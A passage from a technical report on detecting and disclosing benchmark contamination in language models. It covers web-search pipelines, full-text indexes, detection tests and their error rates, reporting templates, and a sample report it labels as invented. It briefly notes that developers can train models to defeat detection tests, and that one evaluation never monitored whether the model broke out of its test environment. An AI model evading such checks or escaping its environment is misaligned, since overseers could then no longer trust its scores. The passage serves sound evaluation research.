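The pipeline does not check the first assumption, because it looks up only the page's address. The page may have changed between the crawl and the Bing search. Common Crawl also warns that its size limits cut off some archived pages, so the saved copy may end before the test question.

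Filtering is a bigger problem. *Infini-gram mini* puts DCLM-baseline, a filtered collection of web text for training language models, at about 17 terabytes and the whole Common Crawl at about 1,000, so a page picked at random from the archive would be unlikely to pass such a filter. Pages with exam questions might pass more often, because filters try to keep informative text, but a developer that decontaminates its data deliberately removes the pages this method finds. The pipeline could then report heavy exposure to items the model was never trained on.

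The search can also miss exposure altogether. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot see data from private databases or paid contributors. Nor can they see licensed text, users' conversations or most post-training data. Qwen 7B scored about 92% on HellaSwag's clean items, higher than the largest Llama 2 model, which has ten times as many parameters. Qwen's developers may have trained it on similar material that the search could not find, or the model may have been good at this task. If the model had seen the clean and flagged items equally often, comparing its scores on them would show no effect from contamination.

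The method is therefore better for comparing benchmarks than for judging a particular model. It provides good evidence that MMLU questions are much more exposed than Winogrande questions, but weak evidence that a given developer trained on 29% of MMLU.

### The pipeline without Bing

The search step no longer works as published. According to Windows Central's *Bing Search APIs to be "decommissioned completely"*, Microsoft announced that it would close the service that lets other companies' programs query Bing on August 11, 2025, including for existing customers. As a replacement, it suggested a product that supplies Bing results to AI agents. Neowin's *Microsoft pulls plug on Bing Search APIs* quotes a complaint that this product does not give developers the raw results, which the pipeline needs to calculate the similarity score.

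The project appears to have been inactive before that. When Ecosyste.ms last copied the code page, in March 2025, the code had not changed for a year. The published results are still useful because anyone can download the matches for all six benchmarks and the answers of a dozen models, then repeat the accuracy comparison or add a new model's answers for the same flagged items. But the flags stop at 2023, so they will miss any item posted since.

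A researcher could also replace Bing with another search engine, but the results would not be directly comparable with those from 2023 because a different engine would find different pages. The Common Crawl step still works. Hugging Face (2026) shows how anyone can query the address index for the April 2026 crawl, which covers about 2.19 billion pages, without downloading it.

### Databases of reported cases

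Other researchers have collected evidence instead of running one large search. The *LM Contamination Index*, hosted by HiTZ, a language technology center in the Basque Country, is a table compiled by hand. It labels a benchmark "contaminated" if someone has found it in the pretraining data or has got a model trained on that data to reproduce some of its items. If the benchmark was found in the data, the table also gives the percentage found. The label "suspicious" means that a model can give details of a benchmark or its structure, but there is no clear evidence that it was trained on the items.

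The index began in 2023 alongside a blog post titled *Did ChatGPT cheat on your test?* Its creators, Sainz, Campos and colleagues (2023), acknowledge that it is incomplete. They advise researchers to run a small contamination experiment before using a benchmark, regardless of the results in the index, and invite others to contribute because there are too many models and benchmarks for one team to cover.

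Several of the same researchers continued this work at CONDA, a 2024 workshop on data contamination, which set up a public database to which anyone could submit reports. The first compilation contained 566 entries from 23 contributors, covering 91 contaminated sources. A source is a training corpus or a model, and it can have many entries because each entry concerns a particular benchmark. The organizers kept the database open for contributions after publishing the compilation.

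Such a database can hold evidence that no single search would find, and a reader can trace each case to whoever reported it. It is less useful for measuring how common contamination is. Contributors choose what to investigate, so well-known benchmarks and models with public data are likely to receive more attention. If a benchmark has no entry for a model, that is probably because nobody has looked. The entries also mix different kinds of evidence, from the measured percentage of benchmark items found in a corpus to a few examples that a model reproduced, and these can't be added together.

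### Searching the full text

*Infini-gram mini* makes the text of Common Crawl directly searchable, without a search engine like Bing. Researchers at the University of Washington, the Allen Institute for AI and Stanford University built the system in 2025. It covers 83 terabytes of text from the Pile, DCLM-baseline and seven monthly crawls from January to July 2025.

Reading through 83 terabytes for every query would take far too long, so the researchers sorted the text in advance. One way to do this is to list every position in the text, ordered alphabetically by the characters that follow it. All occurrences of a phrase are then next to one another in the list, and a program can count them by finding the first and the last. Because the complete list takes up several times as much space as the text, the researchers stored only every 32nd entry, along with a compressed rearrangement of the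 text from which the program can work out the others. This structure, called an FM-index, was already common in genetics.

The finished index takes up 44% as much space as the text, whereas earlier systems needed 2 to 29 times the space of the text they covered. Building it took the equivalent of 99 days on one large computer. The program counts the occurrences of a short phrase in under half a second and those of a 1,000-character passage in up to 25 seconds. It can also retrieve the documents that contain the phrase.

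The researchers used it to check 24 benchmarks, taking at most 1,000 items from each. They searched for the question, or for the passage in reading-comprehension tests, and counted an item as "dirty" if at least 80% of its 50-character runs appeared in the text. Five of the benchmarks are also in Li and colleagues' report:

| Benchmark | Li and colleagues | DCLM-baseline | Monthly crawls, January–June 2025 |
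|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 29.1% | 28.4% | 9.0–13.5% |
| ARC-Challenge | 28.7% | 34.1% | 3.1–11.9% |
| HellaSwag | 12.4% | 0.0% | 0.0–0.1% |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.6% | 1.0% | 0.0–0.2% |
| Winogrande | 1.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The two methods agree fairly well on which benchmarks are most exposed, except for HellaSwag. The likely reason is *Infini-gram mini*'s matching rule. HellaSwag takes much of its text from WikiHow but adds markers such as "[title]" between the parts, so a 50-character run that includes a marker cannot match the original page. METEOR tolerates such insertions, and so did Meta's rule, which found 8.4%. *Infini-gram mini* acknowledges that its search is case-sensitive and can miss copies with small differences. Its figures alone would wrongly suggest that HellaSwag is almost unexposed.

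With the full text, they could examine what surrounded each match. They had a language model sort the dirty items in three of the collections. In DCLM-baseline, 83% appeared with the answer in the benchmark's own format, and another 2% with the answer in ordinary prose. About 11% had no answer, and 1% were false positives. One false positive was the CommonsenseQA question "Where do you buy vegetables?", which matched an unrelated string of everyday sentences. In the January 2025 crawl, 30% had no answer.

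Exposure also varies from one crawl to the next. For GSM8K, a set of math word problems, the dirty share was 0.7% in April 2025, 74.2% in May and 7.3% in June. For MGSM, which consists of translated GSM8K problems, the shares were 0.8%, 72.8% and 6.0%. Perhaps the May crawl reached a few pages that contained most of the benchmark. A developer that used that crawl would have collected nearly three-quarters of the sampled GSM8K items, while one that skipped it might have collected very few. Developers rarely say which crawls they used, so outsiders cannot tell which figure applies to a model.

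Some earlier results from developers show how much public collections can differ from a model's actual training data. OpenAI estimated that 25% of HumanEval was in GPT-4's pretraining data, but *Infini-gram mini* found at most one of the 164 items in any of its collections. Different matching rules explain some of this gap, since OpenAI flagged an item if a single run of text matched. Another likely reason is that copies of programming benchmarks are mostly in code repositories, which developers collect separately from web pages. For MMLU, the public collections may overstate contamination, since OpenAI's estimate for GPT-4 was 0.6%, well below the share found in any of them.

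### The public monitor

The Infini-gram mini team publishes its results on a web page, the *Benchmark Contamination Monitoring System*, where anyone can also submit a benchmark by uploading its items or pointing to a data set on Hugging Face. The results appear in a public table. This is the closest thing to a permanent, public contamination report, although it gives only the share of dirty items and not models' scores.

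The researchers planned to add new crawls as Common Crawl released them, but in August 2026 the monitor's table still ended with the crawl from June 2025. Infini-gram mini's API documentation, *API Endpoint*, lists one newer crawl, from July 2025. Anthropic was collecting web pages for Claude Opus 5 until July 2026, so the monitor misses about a year of pages that could have entered that model's training data. It will also have missed most of the spread of any benchmark released since mid-2025.

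Indexing probably takes too little computing time to be the main obstacle. Each monthly crawl took the equivalent of 10 to 14 days on one computer, and the researchers estimated that the entire archive would take 1,200 days on one computer, or 19 hours on 1,500. But someone has to pay for the storage and keep the service running, and a research team may have little reason to do so after publishing its paper.

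Outsiders can at least check the monitor's figures, which they can't do with most developers' reports. For example, the monitor lists 0.4% of GSM8K as dirty in DCLM-baseline, while a table in the paper lists 5.0%. Anyone can query the search service or download the indexes, so a reader can rerun the search and find out which figure is right.

### When the training data is public

For a few models, these collections are the actual training data. EleutherAI trained its Pythia models on the Pile, so the monitor's finding that 13.2% of the sampled MMLU items are in the Pile directly measures their exposure. Researchers have also searched Dolma, which the first OLMo models were trained on, and OLMo's developers have published their own overlap figures. Before *Infini-gram mini*, contamination searches of this kind had covered at most 12 terabytes. The Allen Institute for AI, which develops OLMo,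 offers OLMoTrace, a tool that finds passages in a model's answer that appear word for word in its training data.

Even when a check searches the right text, its result depends on the matching rule. In the Pile, *Infini-gram mini* found no dirty items from GSM8K or HumanEval, while the study that compared four rules flagged up to about 90% of some mathematics and programming benchmarks at its most lenient settings. Anyone can inspect the matches in the Pile and decide which rule gives the more sensible answer, which outsiders can't do when the training data is unavailable.

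Public post-training data is even more useful, because web archives cannot replace it. Outside researchers were able to find the ZebraLogic puzzles in Olmo 3's reinforcement-learning data only because its developers had released that data. For a commercial model with the same problem, they would have had only the model's answers to examine.

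## Testing a model's answers for signs of memorised questions

Outsiders who cannot search a model's training data can still examine the model. A *detection test* uses the model's answers, or the probabilities it assigns to words, to infer whether it was trained on a particular text. If these tests were accurate, anyone could audit a benchmark score, and developers' disclosures would matter much less.

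### Completing an item from its opening words

The simplest test is to give a model part of an item and check whether it can recite the rest. Liang, Garg and Moghaddam (2025), in *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, tried this on SWE-bench Verified. They showed eight models the code just before each passage that the official fix changed, but not the bug report, and asked them to continue. OpenAI's o3-mini reproduced at least one changed passage exactly in 11.7% of tasks, the lowest share, and Claude 4 Opus did so in 31.6%, the highest.

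These matches are weaker evidence than a long recitation, because a repair may change only one line, which a good programmer could sometimes guess. Liang and colleagues did not run this test on code from outside the benchmark, so they have no baseline to show how much of their percentages could come from lucky guesses.

The test can also miss exposure. *BenchChecker* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model may have memorised how a repair works and still write it differently. *Does Data Contamination Detection Work (Well) for LLMs?* (Fu, Uzuner and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 50 papers on detection and found that models usually reproduce a text word for word only if it appeared repeatedly in their training data.

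### Unusually high token probabilities

Other tests measure how strongly a model expected the wording of an item. The best-known is Min-K%, which Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*. They reasoned that an unfamiliar text usually contains a few words that the model finds very unlikely, and that a text from its training data contains fewer of them. The test keeps only the least likely k% of the tokens and averages the logarithms of their probabilities:

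Min-K% score = average log probability of the k% least likely tokens

With k set to 20, the score for a 40-token question depends on its eight least likely tokens. The tester counts the question as seen if the score is above a chosen threshold.

Researchers usually rate such tests by their AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen seen text scores higher than a randomly chosen unseen one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. Min-K% averaged 0.72 in the original experiments, which used Wikipedia articles about events. The seen articles dated from before 2017 and the unseen ones from 2023 or later, so the two groups differed in date as well as in whether the model had seen them. A model may assign low probability to an article about 2023 because the names in it are new, even if it has memorised nothing from the older articles.

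In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) removed most of this difference. They matched texts from OLMo 2's public training data with unseen texts from the same sources, with similar vocabulary and, where possible, similar dates. Min-K% reached an AUC of 0.66, and the best of 18 methods reached 0.68. When the researchers deliberately mismatched the two groups, AUCs moved by up to 0.42. Curated mathematics data, such as GSM8K problems, was considerably easier to detect than other text, so these averages may understate how well the methods work on mathematics benchmarks.

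An AUC of 0.66 is too low to judge single questions. If the scores of seen and unseen items follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that wrongly flags 5% of unseen items will catch only about 14% of seen ones. The errors are also systematic. *Pretraining Data Detection for Large Language Models* (2024) notes that Min-K% tends to flag unseen text made up of common words, and many benchmark questions use plain language.

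### The published order of the items

*Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) presents a test that limits false accusations. It relies on the usually arbitrary order of the items in a benchmark file. A model that has never seen the file should not assign the published order a higher probability than any other, but one that has memorised part of the file may do so, because it has learned which item follows which.

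The tester calculates the probability that the model assigns to the whole file in its published order, then does the same for many random shuffles. The p-value is:

p = (number of shuffles the model finds more probable + 1) ÷ (number of shuffles + 1)

If the model has not seen the file, the published order is equally likely to take any place in the ranking. With 99 shuffles, it would come first by chance one time in 100, so a first place gives a p-value of 0.01. A tester who reports contamination only when p is below 0.05 will wrongly flag a clean model in at most about 5% of tests.

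Very small p-values would require a huge number of shuffles. Oren and colleagues avoided this by dividing the file into 50 blocks and shuffling the items within each. They then tested whether, across the blocks, the published order was more probable than the average shuffle.

To find out how often a test set must appear in the training data for the test to detect it, the researchers trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on Wikipedia text and ten test sets, most of about 1,000 items. The test detected all seven sets that appeared ten or more times and none of the three that appeared once. In a further experiment, it began to detect sets reliably at about four copies.

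Oren and colleagues then applied the test to four open models and eight benchmarks. Apart from MMLU, the only low p-value was 0.001, for Mistral 7B on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. With about 30 tests, at least one p-value this low would occur by chance about 3% of the time, and they caution against treating the result as proof.

MMLU shows how the guarantee can fail. The test flagged 14 of MMLU's 57 subject files for either GPT-2, which is older than MMLU, or a model trained only on medical papers. Neither model can have seen the questions, so the order of these files was probably not arbitrary. On the other 43 files, Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B had p-values of 0.014 and 0.011. This is weak evidence of exposure, but it agrees with Meta's own search of Llama 2's training data.

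The order test detects contamination only if the model was trained on the benchmark file, or a long part of it, in its published order. It would miss the MMLU questions that Li and colleagues found on exam-preparation sites, as well as paraphrased questions. The test also needs token probabilities, which many commercial services do not provide.

### Scores on equivalent new items

A tester who can see only a model's answers can compare its score on a benchmark with its score on new items that should be equally hard. *ConStat* (2024) turns this comparison into a statistical test and distinguishes three cases. The model's advantage may disappear when the tester rewords the questions, when they are replaced with new questions of the same kind, or only on a different benchmark for the same task. The study found very high contamination in Mistral 7B and Yi 34B, and high contamination in Llama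 3 70B. Among the models Li and colleagues had tested, a Yi model also showed the largest gain on leaked questions.

This approach measures whether a result carries over to other questions, which is what readers of a score most want to know. It doesn't establish why a score fails to carry over. The developer may have trained heavily on similar material without including any test items, and *ConStat* counts this as contamination because it defines the term by performance.

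The comparison can also be unreliable if the new items are easier than the originals, as Anthropic's rewritten chart questions probably were, or too similar to them. For example, training on duplicates of murder mysteries raised Olmo 3's score just as much on mysteries it had not seen. Testing it on new mysteries from the same source would therefore not have revealed the contamination, but a different reasoning benchmark might have.

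### Naming the faulty file

Liang and colleagues designed another test for SWE-bench Verified. They gave ten models from OpenAI and Anthropic a bug report and the name of the software project, but no code or list of files, and asked which file needed changing. An answer counted as correct if it exactly matched a file that the official repair changed.

OpenAI's o3 answered 76% of the benchmark's tasks correctly. On 245 tasks from seven popular Python projects outside the benchmark, such as NumPy and PyTorch, the highest score was 53% according to the paper's text, though its chart shows 55% for o3 and 56% for Claude 4 Opus. Some bug reports mention a file, which makes the question easy. With those reports excluded, o3 still scored higher on the benchmark (70%) than on the outside projects (47%).

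The researchers also collected a third set of tasks, 217 bug reports from the benchmark's own projects, most of them written after the original benchmark. The chart shows o3 at 59% on these. Most of its drop from 76% to 55% was therefore between older and newer tasks from the same projects, so general familiarity with those projects cannot easily explain it.

This pattern suggests that the models had seen the benchmark's tasks or their repairs, but it has other possible explanations. Engineers selected the Verified tasks partly for clear descriptions, which also make the right file easier to guess. The newer reports may concern files that the projects added or moved after the models' training. Liang and colleagues compared project size and report length for some of their test sets, but not for the 245 outside tasks. Finally, a model may know where Django keeps its form-handling code, which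 is useful knowledge, without ever having seen the repair.

Prathifkumar, Mathews and Nagappan (2026), in *Does SWE-Bench-Verified Test Agent Ability or Model Memory?*, found an even wider gap with two Claude models. Given only the bug report, the models named every file in the official repair for 65% and 63% of SWE-bench Verified tasks, compared with 8% to 19% on other sets of Python bugs. Naming every file is harder when a repair involves several, so part of this gap probably comes from differences in the number of files per repair. The models named at least one correct file for 73% and 71% of the Verified tasks and for 30% to 45% of the others, which is still a large difference.

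Wu and colleagues combine a model's answers with public records. They first ask the model to complete snippets that recur in one project but are rare elsewhere and hard to guess. If the model completes enough of them, the project was probably in its training data. They then check whether the official repair was still in the project's code at the model's training cutoff. The method reached an AUC of about 0.9 on three open models with known training data.

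Wu and colleagues then applied the method to leading submissions on two public leaderboards. When they left out the flagged tasks, most submissions' success rates on medium-difficulty tasks fell by more than 20% in relative terms. The drop shrank from 40% for 2023 submissions to 5% for 2025 submissions, which they attribute to better general ability in newer models. However, the remaining tasks are often ones whose repairs programmers later rewrote, and these may be harder for reasons unrelated to memorisation.

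### How often the tests are right

Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, provide the broadest evidence on errors. They ran three recent tests on 25 models and compared 335 results with what was known about the models' training. Of these results, 201 (60%) correctly identified whether the model had trained on the data in question. Inconclusive results did not count as correct.

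Each of the three tests judges a whole data set by combining weak signals from many items:

- LLM Dataset Inference compares token probabilities on the suspect items with those on similar items that the model has not seen.
- Post-Hoc Dataset Inference does the same, but uses a language model to write the unseen items.
- CoDeC places one item from the data set in front of another. This usually makes a model more confident about the second item, but it may have the opposite effect if the model has memorised the data.

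The model had not trained on the data in 220 of the 335 cases, so a tester who always answered "not trained on" would have been right more often than the tests were.

| Test | Correct results | Correct if the answer were always "not trained on" |
|---|---|---|
| LLM Dataset Inference | 105 of 144 (73%) | 96 of 144 (67%) |
| Post-Hoc Dataset Inference | 25 of 47 (53%) | 28 of 47 (60%) |
| CoDeC | 71 of 144 (49%) | 96 of 144 (67%) |

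Even for LLM Dataset Inference, the most accurate of the three, 14 of its 37 positive results were wrong, and it missed 25 of the 48 real cases of training. It worked well when the unseen items closely matched the suspect ones. But it wrongly reported that all three OLMo 2 models had trained on the training portions of MMLU and DROP. The unseen items in those checks came from the benchmarks' test portions, which probably differ from the training portions in style or difficulty. An outsider who suspects that the test portion has leaked would have to find or write matching items that the model cannot have seen.

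*Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues, 2026), which introduced CoDeC, reported a near-perfect AUC of 99.9%. However, that test compared known training collections with newer benchmarks, news and websites, which are different kinds of text. When Zarzecki and colleagues tested CoDeC on two portions of the same data set, it usually gave both similar scores. This is a serious limitation, because developers may legitimately train on a benchmark's training portion but not on its test portion. Zawalski and colleagues also say that a high score does not prove that a data set was in the training data.

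The 60% figure depends on the mix of cases, and Zarzecki and colleagues used default settings that might not suit every task. Other studies reached similar conclusions. Fu and colleagues identified eight assumptions behind detection tests and found that six can fail. They also checked three of these assumptions experimentally. On pretraining data, the tests did little better than guessing, with average AUCs of about 0.49 to 0.53. On fine-tuning data, results ranged from near chance to an AUC of 0.99 for one medical data set. Detection may therefore work better for some post-training leaks, which searches of pretraining data miss.

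*The Poisoned Chalice of LLM Evaluation Report* describes a 2026 competition, organised by Katzy, Al-Kaswan and colleagues, to detect which code files a model had trained on. The organisers kept only files that a simple program could not sort into trained-on and unseen by vocabulary alone. The winning method reached AUCs of 0.77 and 0.75 on two models, while methods based on simple probabilities scored between 0.56 and 0.61. The winning method also examined the model's internal calculations, so outsiders could not use it on a commercial model whose weights are secret. The organisers note that being almost certain about the flagged files means missing most of the other files the model trained on.

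### When a test finds nothing

A negative result may mean that the benchmark is clean or that the test was too weak. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, show how to estimate the smallest leak that a test could be expected to find. For a test with a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detection, the approximate formula is:

smallest detectable share ≈ 2.49 ÷ (e × √m)

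Here m is the number of items tested, and e is the difference between the average scores of seen and unseen items, divided by the standard deviation of the unseen items' scores. An AUC of 0.66, which Min-K% achieved on OLMo 2, corresponds to an e of about 0.6 if the scores follow bell curves of equal width. The test should then detect a leak of 13% or more of the items if there are 1,000 of them, but only a leak of about 32% or more if there are 164, as in HumanEval. OpenAI's own search found 25% of HumanEval in GPT-4's pretraining data, and a test of this strength would miss a leak of that size about four times in ten.

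The formula also overestimates the chance of detection for small samples. Shihab and colleagues ran nine experiments with the sample sizes it gave, and the chance of detection was below 80% in all of them. To calculate e, a tester also needs two comparable sets of items, one the model is known to have seen and one it is known not to have seen. A developer can pick these from its records, but outsiders generally can't for a closed model.

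These tests may miss some leaks. Shihab and colleagues added four copies of SQuAD items to the training of a small model. Exact copies left the clearest signal and paraphrases a weaker one. When they trained the model on only the answers, they could not distinguish any signal from that of ordinary further training. A developer can also train a model so that these tests fail to detect leaks.

### Using the tests to challenge a developer's report

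The meaning of a positive result depends on the test. If a model recites a long, distinctive part of an item, that is strong evidence that it was trained on the item. A very low p-value in the order test is strong evidence that it was trained on the file, provided the order was arbitrary. Neither test measures how much this training raised the score. A large drop on well-matched new items is good evidence that the score overstates the model's ability, whatever the cause. A high Min-K% or CoDeC score justifies further investigation but not an accusation.

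A negative result can at most rule out the kind and amount of exposure that the test could have detected, so it cannot support a general claim that a benchmark is clean. The order test, for example, can at most rule out exposure to several copies of the file in its published order.

The tests are therefore more useful for disputing a developer's claim than for confirming it. If a developer reports that it removed every copy of a benchmark, one convincing recitation by the model is reason enough to ask for an explanation, and the developer can search its data for the source. If outsiders find nothing, readers still need the developer's search to learn how many items leaked, whether the answers were included and at what stage they entered training.

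## What a public contamination report would have to state

Since 2023, researchers have proposed several standards for what developers publish about their internal checks. Some researchers want overlap figures, and others want a form to accompany each score. The most general templates cover everything about an evaluation except contamination.

### Overlap figures, by any method

The simplest request, from Zhang and colleagues, is that developers who publish scores on public benchmarks should also publish overlap figures for those benchmarks, release their training data, or do both. They compare this to statisticians' convention of publishing confidence intervals with their results. The request covers only benchmarks whose scores a developer chooses to publish, and it lets the developer choose how to measure overlap.

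Zhang and colleagues leave the choice of method open because they think every current method has serious limitations and do not want to endorse one. They hope that more disclosure will lead to better methods. But without a common method, readers cannot compare the results, and even two models from the same developer can have overlap figures that differ for no clear reason.

### The shared protocol that did not spread

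The same researchers had also tried to get developers to use one method. Their protocol divided the work so that the training data never left the company:

1. The researchers publish the test items and the scripts.
2. The developer runs a script over its training data, which gives every test item an overlap score.
3. The researchers combine these scores into figures for each benchmark and publish only the combined figures.

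The developer's search takes the most computation because training sets are often several terabytes in size. The researchers can then try different ways of combining the scores without asking for another search.

They applied the protocol to the benchmarks in HELM, a collection of language-model tests maintained at Stanford. The script looked for shared runs of 13 tokens, checking questions and reference answers separately, and calculated three measures for each. Their example uses three-word runs and the sentence "this is a fake example sentence for showing how we compute metrics", and supposes that the training data contains "this is a", "is a fake" and "for showing how".

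| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Binary overlap | At least one run matches | 1 |
| Jaccard overlap | 3 of the 10 runs match | 30% |
| Token overlap | 7 of the 12 words lie in a matching run | 58% |

At a 50% threshold, this sentence would count as present in the training data by token overlap but not by Jaccard overlap. The same search produces all three measures, so reporting them together takes almost no extra work.

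The protocol also defined two summary categories. An item had "possible" overlap if any run from it matched, with separate counts for questions and answers. It had "likely" overlap if at least 80% of the tokens in both the question and the answer matched. The "likely" category is much closer to what readers want to know, because it requires the answer to have leaked too.

Meta, Cohere and Writer showed interest, but few other developers followed. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to a lack of incentives. Almost all the developers involved were willing to share a score for each item if they could withhold the item's identity and the matching text. One was willing to share the matching text, which let the researchers calculate new measures without going back to the company. Another ran only an early version of the script, which used binary overlap, and the researchers never got it rerun.

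### A record for each score

Angulo and colleagues propose a four-field form for whoever publishes a score to fill in. The fields cover scores for subgroups of the items, how the tester ran the model (including the software, its version and the number of attempts), contamination, and whether anyone can generate new items from a published procedure.

In the contamination field, the reporter marks each of the five types of leak as "controlled", "not controlled", "unknown" or "not applicable". An "unknown" should come with one of three reasons. "Unverifiable" means no reporter could know, "not assessed" means the reporter could have checked but did not, and "withheld" means the reporter knows the answer but is keeping it confidential.

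The form should accompany each score rather than the benchmark, because run-time contamination depends on the particular test. The Contamination Transparency Card, which Nourbakhsh, Sirjani and colleagues proposed in 2026 after reviewing 55 studies, instead documents a benchmark when it is released, according to Angulo and colleagues. It sorts overlap into exact copies, surface changes (such as paraphrase), changes that keep only the meaning (such as translation), and shared task formats. These categories help describe what a search could detect, but the card has no field for what happened in a particular test.

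Angulo and colleagues' own example shows how easily a form can overstate what the tester checked. It describes a test of clinical genetics and marks answers found during the run as "controlled", because the tester switched off the network and read the transcripts. But nobody monitored whether the model broke out of its test environment, so under the form's rules the entry should be "unknown". The authors point this out, and their checking program flags the record.

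The larger problem for a developer's report is that the form records a status instead of a measurement. A developer could mark direct leaks as "controlled" after filtering on canary strings or after the much greater effort of searching every training stage for paraphrases. Readers would still need the matching rule and the results.

### What general templates add

Three broader templates say little or nothing about contamination, but each has something that a contamination report needs.

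STREAM is a reporting standard for tests of whether models could help people make chemical or biological weapons. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues developed it in consultation with 23 experts, some from AI companies (*STREAM (ChemBio)*, 2025). None of its 28 criteria concerns contamination, but under the standard a report should give the exact model version, the number of runs, a measure of uncertainty and results under alternative test conditions. When publishing a detail would be dangerous, the developer can show it to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and include a statement from that body in the report. Outsiders can also use the standard to grade what developers publish, as *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) did with three reports from spring 2025.

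Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues (2025), in *EvalCards*, propose a one-page summary of a model's evaluations. The page has no contamination field either, though a developer could report contamination in the footnotes. Their main addition is a procedure for challenging a claim, with a named team, published deadlines and corrections when the challenger is right. They also filled in the page for three models, using public documents. For Google's Gemini Flash 2.0, they could not establish the scoring metric for any of the 13 benchmarks, and a template cannot supply that information if the developer never published it.

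The similarly named Evaluation Cards are a working website. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) reports that the site covers 101,843 results from 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. The paper lists contamination among the things evaluators should deal with before a test, but the site's data format has no field for it. A warning can appear only in the free-text notes on a benchmark's limitations and risks, which are the same for every model, even though models differ in their exposure to the benchmark. The format does have fields for confidence intervals, the identity of each test item used, and a file of item-by-item results with a checksum (a short code that changes if anyone alters the file), so item-level contamination flags would be easy to add.

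| Proposal | Describes | Entry on contamination | What else it contributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Each benchmark a developer reports | Overlap figures and method, or the data | Shared scripts and item-level scores, in the protocol |
| Angulo and colleagues | Each published score | A status for five types of leak | Conditions of the run, reasons for "unknown" |
| Contamination Transparency Card | A benchmark at release | Four forms of overlap | Separates copies from paraphrases and translations |
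| STREAM (McCaslin and colleagues) | Evaluations in a model report | None | Model version, uncertainty, outside attestation |
| EvalCards (Dhar and colleagues) | A model | None | A way to challenge claims |
| Evaluation Cards (Reuel and colleagues) | Each published result | Free text about the benchmark | Intervals, item identities, result files |

### The minimum contents

None of these proposals would be enough alone. Combined with the problems found in developers' past checks, they suggest eight things a contamination report has to state.

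1. The exact versions of the model and the benchmark, and which items the developer used. McCaslin and colleagues note that OpenAI tested its o3 model on an open-ended version of ProtocolQA, a biology benchmark that originally had multiple-choice questions. A leaked list of answer options would help much less with the open-ended version.

2. Each stage of the training data, the dates it covers, how much of it the developer searched, and when. A search of pretraining data alone leaves out the stages where leaks may last longest. The dates matter because a clean result expires. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, points out that the next web crawl can contaminate a benchmark that is clean today.

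3. The matching rule, in enough detail for someone else to program it, and preferably the code. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a paper on a family of open models, gives a good example. The developers name the public tool they used and explain that they raised its run length for questions from five tokens to eight, so that a match needs a longer overlap. They add that rare runs count for more than common ones and that short items have to match more closely than long ones.

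4. The share of flagged items on every benchmark for which the developer publishes a score, with separate figures for items found with and without their answers. The developer should also say whether it took these figures before or after removing matching text.

5. The scores on all items, flagged items and clean items, with the number of items in each group and a confidence interval.

6. A file that marks each item as flagged or clean and says whether the model answered it correctly.

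7. The conditions of the run, such as whether the model had tools or internet access, how many attempts it had, and whether anyone reviewed the transcripts.

8. What the developer did not check, and why. The K2-Horizon developers state plainly that their search will not find a paraphrased or translated item.

A developer would have to repeat this reporting for each new model, or say which parts of an earlier report still apply. Developers do not always keep up their reporting from one release to the next. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) compared successive releases in ten model families on 24 requirements about pretraining. Later releases stopped meeting a requirement 38 times and began meeting one 28 times.

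Their audit also shows a difficulty with the fourth entry. They used a criterion from the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a scoring system for developers' disclosures, and gave no credit for overlap figures that covered only selected benchmarks. None of their 41 entries passed, including Llama 3.1 and OLMo, which had both passed Zhang and colleagues' more lenient test. A strict rule discourages developers from reporting only their cleanest benchmarks, but it gives no more credit to a developer that checked 15 benchmarks, as Meta did for Llama 3.1, than to one that checked none. A report would be more informative if it listed every benchmark and marked the unchecked ones "not checked".

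A sentence on what the results mean for the developer's claims would also help. In 2023 Sainz and colleagues called for ways to flag published work affected by contamination, giving the evidence and explaining how it affects the conclusions. A developer could do this itself and add an address for challenges of the kind Dhar and colleagues recommend.

### A sample report

The report below illustrates the format. Its model (Heron 3), benchmark (TownLaw) and figures are invented. The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals.

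| Entry | Invented report for Heron 3 on TownLaw |
|---|---|
| Versions | Heron 3, release of June 2, 2026. TownLaw 1.2, all 1,000 multiple-choice questions |
| Pretraining data | Text collected up to January 31, 2026. Searched in full, May 9–10, 2026 |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement-learning data | Created up to April 30, 2026. Searched in full on May 11, 2026, except for user conversations |
| Text removed before training | Documents containing TownLaw's canary string. The figures below describe what remained |
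| Matching rule | Lower case, no punctuation. Flagged if at least 50% of the question's tokens lie in 8-token runs found in the training data. Answer counted as exposed if it appears within 200 tokens of the match. Code published |
| Flagged items | 120 (12.0%), of which 75 with the answer and 45 without |
| Score, all items | 771 of 1,000, or 77.1% (74.5–79.7) |
| Score, clean items | 669 of 880, or 76.0% (73.2–78.8) |
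| Score, flagged items | 102 of 120, or 85.0% (78.6–91.4) |
| Estimated inflation | 1.1 points (0.2–1.9) |
| Conditions of the run | One attempt per question, no tools, no internet access |
| Not checked | Paraphrases and translations (not assessed). User conversations (not assessed). Whether flagged items are easier (not assessed). Names of licensed data sets (withheld under contract) |

The accompanying file would have a row for each question:

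| Item | Question overlap | Answer nearby | Stage | Flagged | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0017 | 100% | Yes | Pretraining | Yes | Correct |
| 0018 | 38% | No | Pretraining | No | Wrong |
| 0019 | 64% | No | Fine-tuning | Yes | Correct |

Heron 3 scored 9 points higher on the flagged items, and since these are 12% of the benchmark, they raise the overall score by about 1.1 points. A reader who thinks the 50% threshold is too lenient could lower it to 30%, which would also flag item 0018, and recalculate the results from the file.

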